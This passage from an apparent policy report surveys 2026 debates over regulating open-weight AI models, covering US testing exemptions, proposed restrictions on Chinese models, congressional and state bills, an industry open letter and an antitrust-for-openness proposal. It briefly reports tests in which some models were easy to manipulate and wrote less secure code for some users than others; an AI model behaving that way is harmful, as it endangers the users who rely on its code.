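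Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government wanted to test only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and could get access to them up to 30 days before release. It might review open-weight models later if there was a breakthrough in their development. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so these details depend on unnamed sources.

Under the exemption, the government tests models that their owners can still patch or withdraw, but not models that nobody can recall. Since the best open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, tests of closed models give the government some warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. But they don't measure how capable a particular open-weight model is or how easily someone can remove its refusals. CAISI did assess Kimi K3, but that assessment gives the government no chance to prevent the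 next release.

The US government was also considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning specific models to banning all of them. By mid-October, the government had not put any of the developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) instead describes a mix of limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation, and support for American alternatives.

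In November officials were discussing a milder measure. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. This would include Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage such use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the government.

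Officials and commentators have two worries about these models, and a single measure rarely addresses both. The first is that anyone could use a powerful model to attack others. A disclosure rule doesn't prevent this, because a criminal group won't post the required notice. A strong American open-weight model would pose the same danger.

The second concern is that the models could harm the people who rely on them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to manipulate than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. It also points out that the Chinese models' developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. Disclosure could help, because customers would know what they were using.

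Any rule about Chinese models has to define them, which is difficult. If the rule covered only models released by Chinese companies, a company could evade it by fine-tuning Qwen and giving the result an American name. A rule that covered every model trained on the outputs of Chinese models would include Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained from scratch in the United States but fine-tuned using answers from Qwen models.

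### Bills in Congress and state laws

On 1 September 2026, Congress advanced Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the bill would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of using models from foreign adversaries. As described there, it would not ban foreign models or require anyone to test American ones.

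Two other drafts deal with safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June House proposal by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would cover developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety plan, hire independent auditors every six months, and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

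The revenue limit protects universities and non-profits, but revenue is a poor measure of danger when the product is free. A well-funded start-up could publish a highly capable model while earning very little.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. For open weights, this blocking power would be useful only if officials could act before publication.

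Both drafts would also limit state laws. The House version would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems, though states could still regulate how people use them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law has no general exemption for open weights, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. But the compute threshold is ten times the EU's and about 90 times the compute used to train Olmo 3's base model, so these laws don't affect any of the reproductions described in earlier sections.

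### China's support for open models

Chinese state media present open models as a national strength. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, argues that openness depends on sharing and collaboration, and accuses the United States of a double standard for promoting its own open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. It cites figures from Vercel, an American company whose gateway connects developers to many models. On 25 August, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, processed 54% of the gateway's tokens. The figure covers only one service on one day, but it shows that some developers rely heavily on these models.

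The charge of a double standard is partly fair, since many of the risks of open weights don't depend on the developer's nationality. But China's openness has limits too. Its companies have to follow state content rules, and any behaviour those rules led a developer to train into a model is still there when the weights are published.

Some Chinese developers have begun to limit how they release models. Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot put limits in Kimi K3's licence for commercial reasons. Because companies made these decisions, they are weak evidence that the Chinese government has become less willing to see weights published.

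### The July letter

The prospect of American restrictions led to an open letter on 24 July 2026. The version on Nvidia's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed after the first group.

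The letter's economic argument is that open weights let hospitals, factories and start-ups use advanced AI without training a model themselves or depending on one supplier. They can also keep their data on their own computers and choose a cheap model for a simple job. Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz had already argued in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (April 2026) that the country supplying the models others build on would supply the infrastructure of the world's AI systems.

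The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find faults in open models as programmers do in open-source software.

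LLaMA's leak showed that restricted weights don't always stay restricted, and research on open models has exposed faults that testers could not have traced in a closed one. The comparison with open-source software is a weaker argument for openness. Maintainers can usually fix a security flaw once someone finds it, and users benefit from installing the fix, but a person who wants harmful answers has no reason to switch to a model that refuses more reliably.

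The letter asks politicians to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing, datasets and evaluation tools. It also defends distillation as a normal technique and says targeted legal measures should deal with unlawful copying of closed models. It doesn't suggest how the government would recognise when a restriction was no longer premature. NTIA had at least advised officials to watch for that point.

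Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports a more practical objection from Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, who said a ban would set an awful precedent. Companies that had built products on a banned model would have to replace it, and others might hesitate to build on open models that the government could ban next.

### Anthropic's alternative and other positions

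Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times, which describes the August exemption as a setback for him. The case for review is strongest for open weights, because their release cannot be undone. Reviewers would also judge a model by what it can do rather than by its licence or country of origin.

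However, American law can't easily impose a review on a developer in Beijing. If only American companies had to wait for approval, Chinese models could replace theirs, which is the letter's point about driving innovation overseas. The government could forbid American cloud companies to offer unreviewed models, but private users could still download them. The review would also need clear criteria, or officials could block an open model to protect a favoured company.

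Advocates of open data complain that the dispute is almost entirely about weights. The July letter asks for public investment in shared datasets but doesn't ask developers to publish their own training data. It claims that open weights let a broad community examine models, which is true of the models' behaviour and internal activations. But researchers also need the training data to find out which text caused a fault, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2. A government that wanted openness for safety could reserve its grants or exemptions for developers who publish both weights and training data.

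Safety researchers hold different views on restricting open models. Of those discussed earlier, Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of marginal risk before anyone restricts a model, while Özcan and colleagues object to developers making that decision alone. Both positions are compatible with publishing Olmo 3 and with withholding a future model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The companies' positions also fit their business interests.

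| Company | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposes early restrictions | Sells the processors that people need to run downloaded models |
| Microsoft and Google | Oppose early restrictions | Sell access to open models through their cloud services |
| Replit | Opposes a ban | Builds products on models and benefits from low prices |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter | Sells closed models, and faces price pressure from Chinese ones |
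| Anthropic | Wants mandatory reviews of open and closed models | Sells closed models, and faces price pressure from Chinese ones |

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. For OpenAI, that would be in tension with its signature. The non-profits that publish training data have less to sell, although Ai2's new computing cluster depends partly on Nvidia's support. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check each claim independently.

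### Trading an antitrust exemption for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain between the two sides. The leading American AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour, a guarantee that the government won't prosecute them for cooperating against security threats such as model theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a company could use the safe harbour only if it promised to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

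The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open ones too irregularly for anyone to plan around. Regular releases would give customers a dependable alternative. Many hosts could offer the same weights, and competition between them would push prices down towards the cost of computing.

Each model would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the company's best product not to reveal the company's secrets. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. The number could also shrink, because if Chinese models become more dangerous as they improve, an American model good enough to replace them may fail the risk evaluation.

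A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, since a company that missed a release could lose its legal protection. The proposal would work better if a failed evaluation excused the company from publishing. It still has an advantage over a ban, because it gives users a reason to switch, whereas a ban tries to stop them from downloading.

### Whom a rule can reach

Governments can direct a rule at several groups, and each leaves some copies out of reach.

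| Target | What a government can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before publication | Tests, early access for defenders, delay | Developers in countries that don't cooperate |
| Developer, after publication | Documents, fines, an end to official downloads | Copies that people already have |
| Websites that share model files | Removal of a model | Torrents, foreign sites and renamed versions |
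| Cloud companies that run models | Screening of requests, checks on customers, a ban on certain models | Private servers |
| Companies that put models in products | Disclosure, safety checks, a change of model | People who want to misuse the model |
| Individual users | Punishment for fraud, hacking and other crimes | Misuse that nobody detects or traces |

Before publication, developers are the best target for regulation because they are few and still have the only copy of the model. The EU's duties and Amodei's proposed reviews both rely on this. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

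Chips are one such chokepoint. On 16 November 2026 the American government issued rules limiting remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The rules may slow training of new models, but they don't affect weights that are already public.

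Cloud companies matter most for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. A rule for cloud hosts would miss small models that fit on a laptop, and even large ones are becoming easier to run privately. Someone who can afford the two Apple desktop computers needed to run Muse Spark 1.2 doesn't have to use a cloud company.
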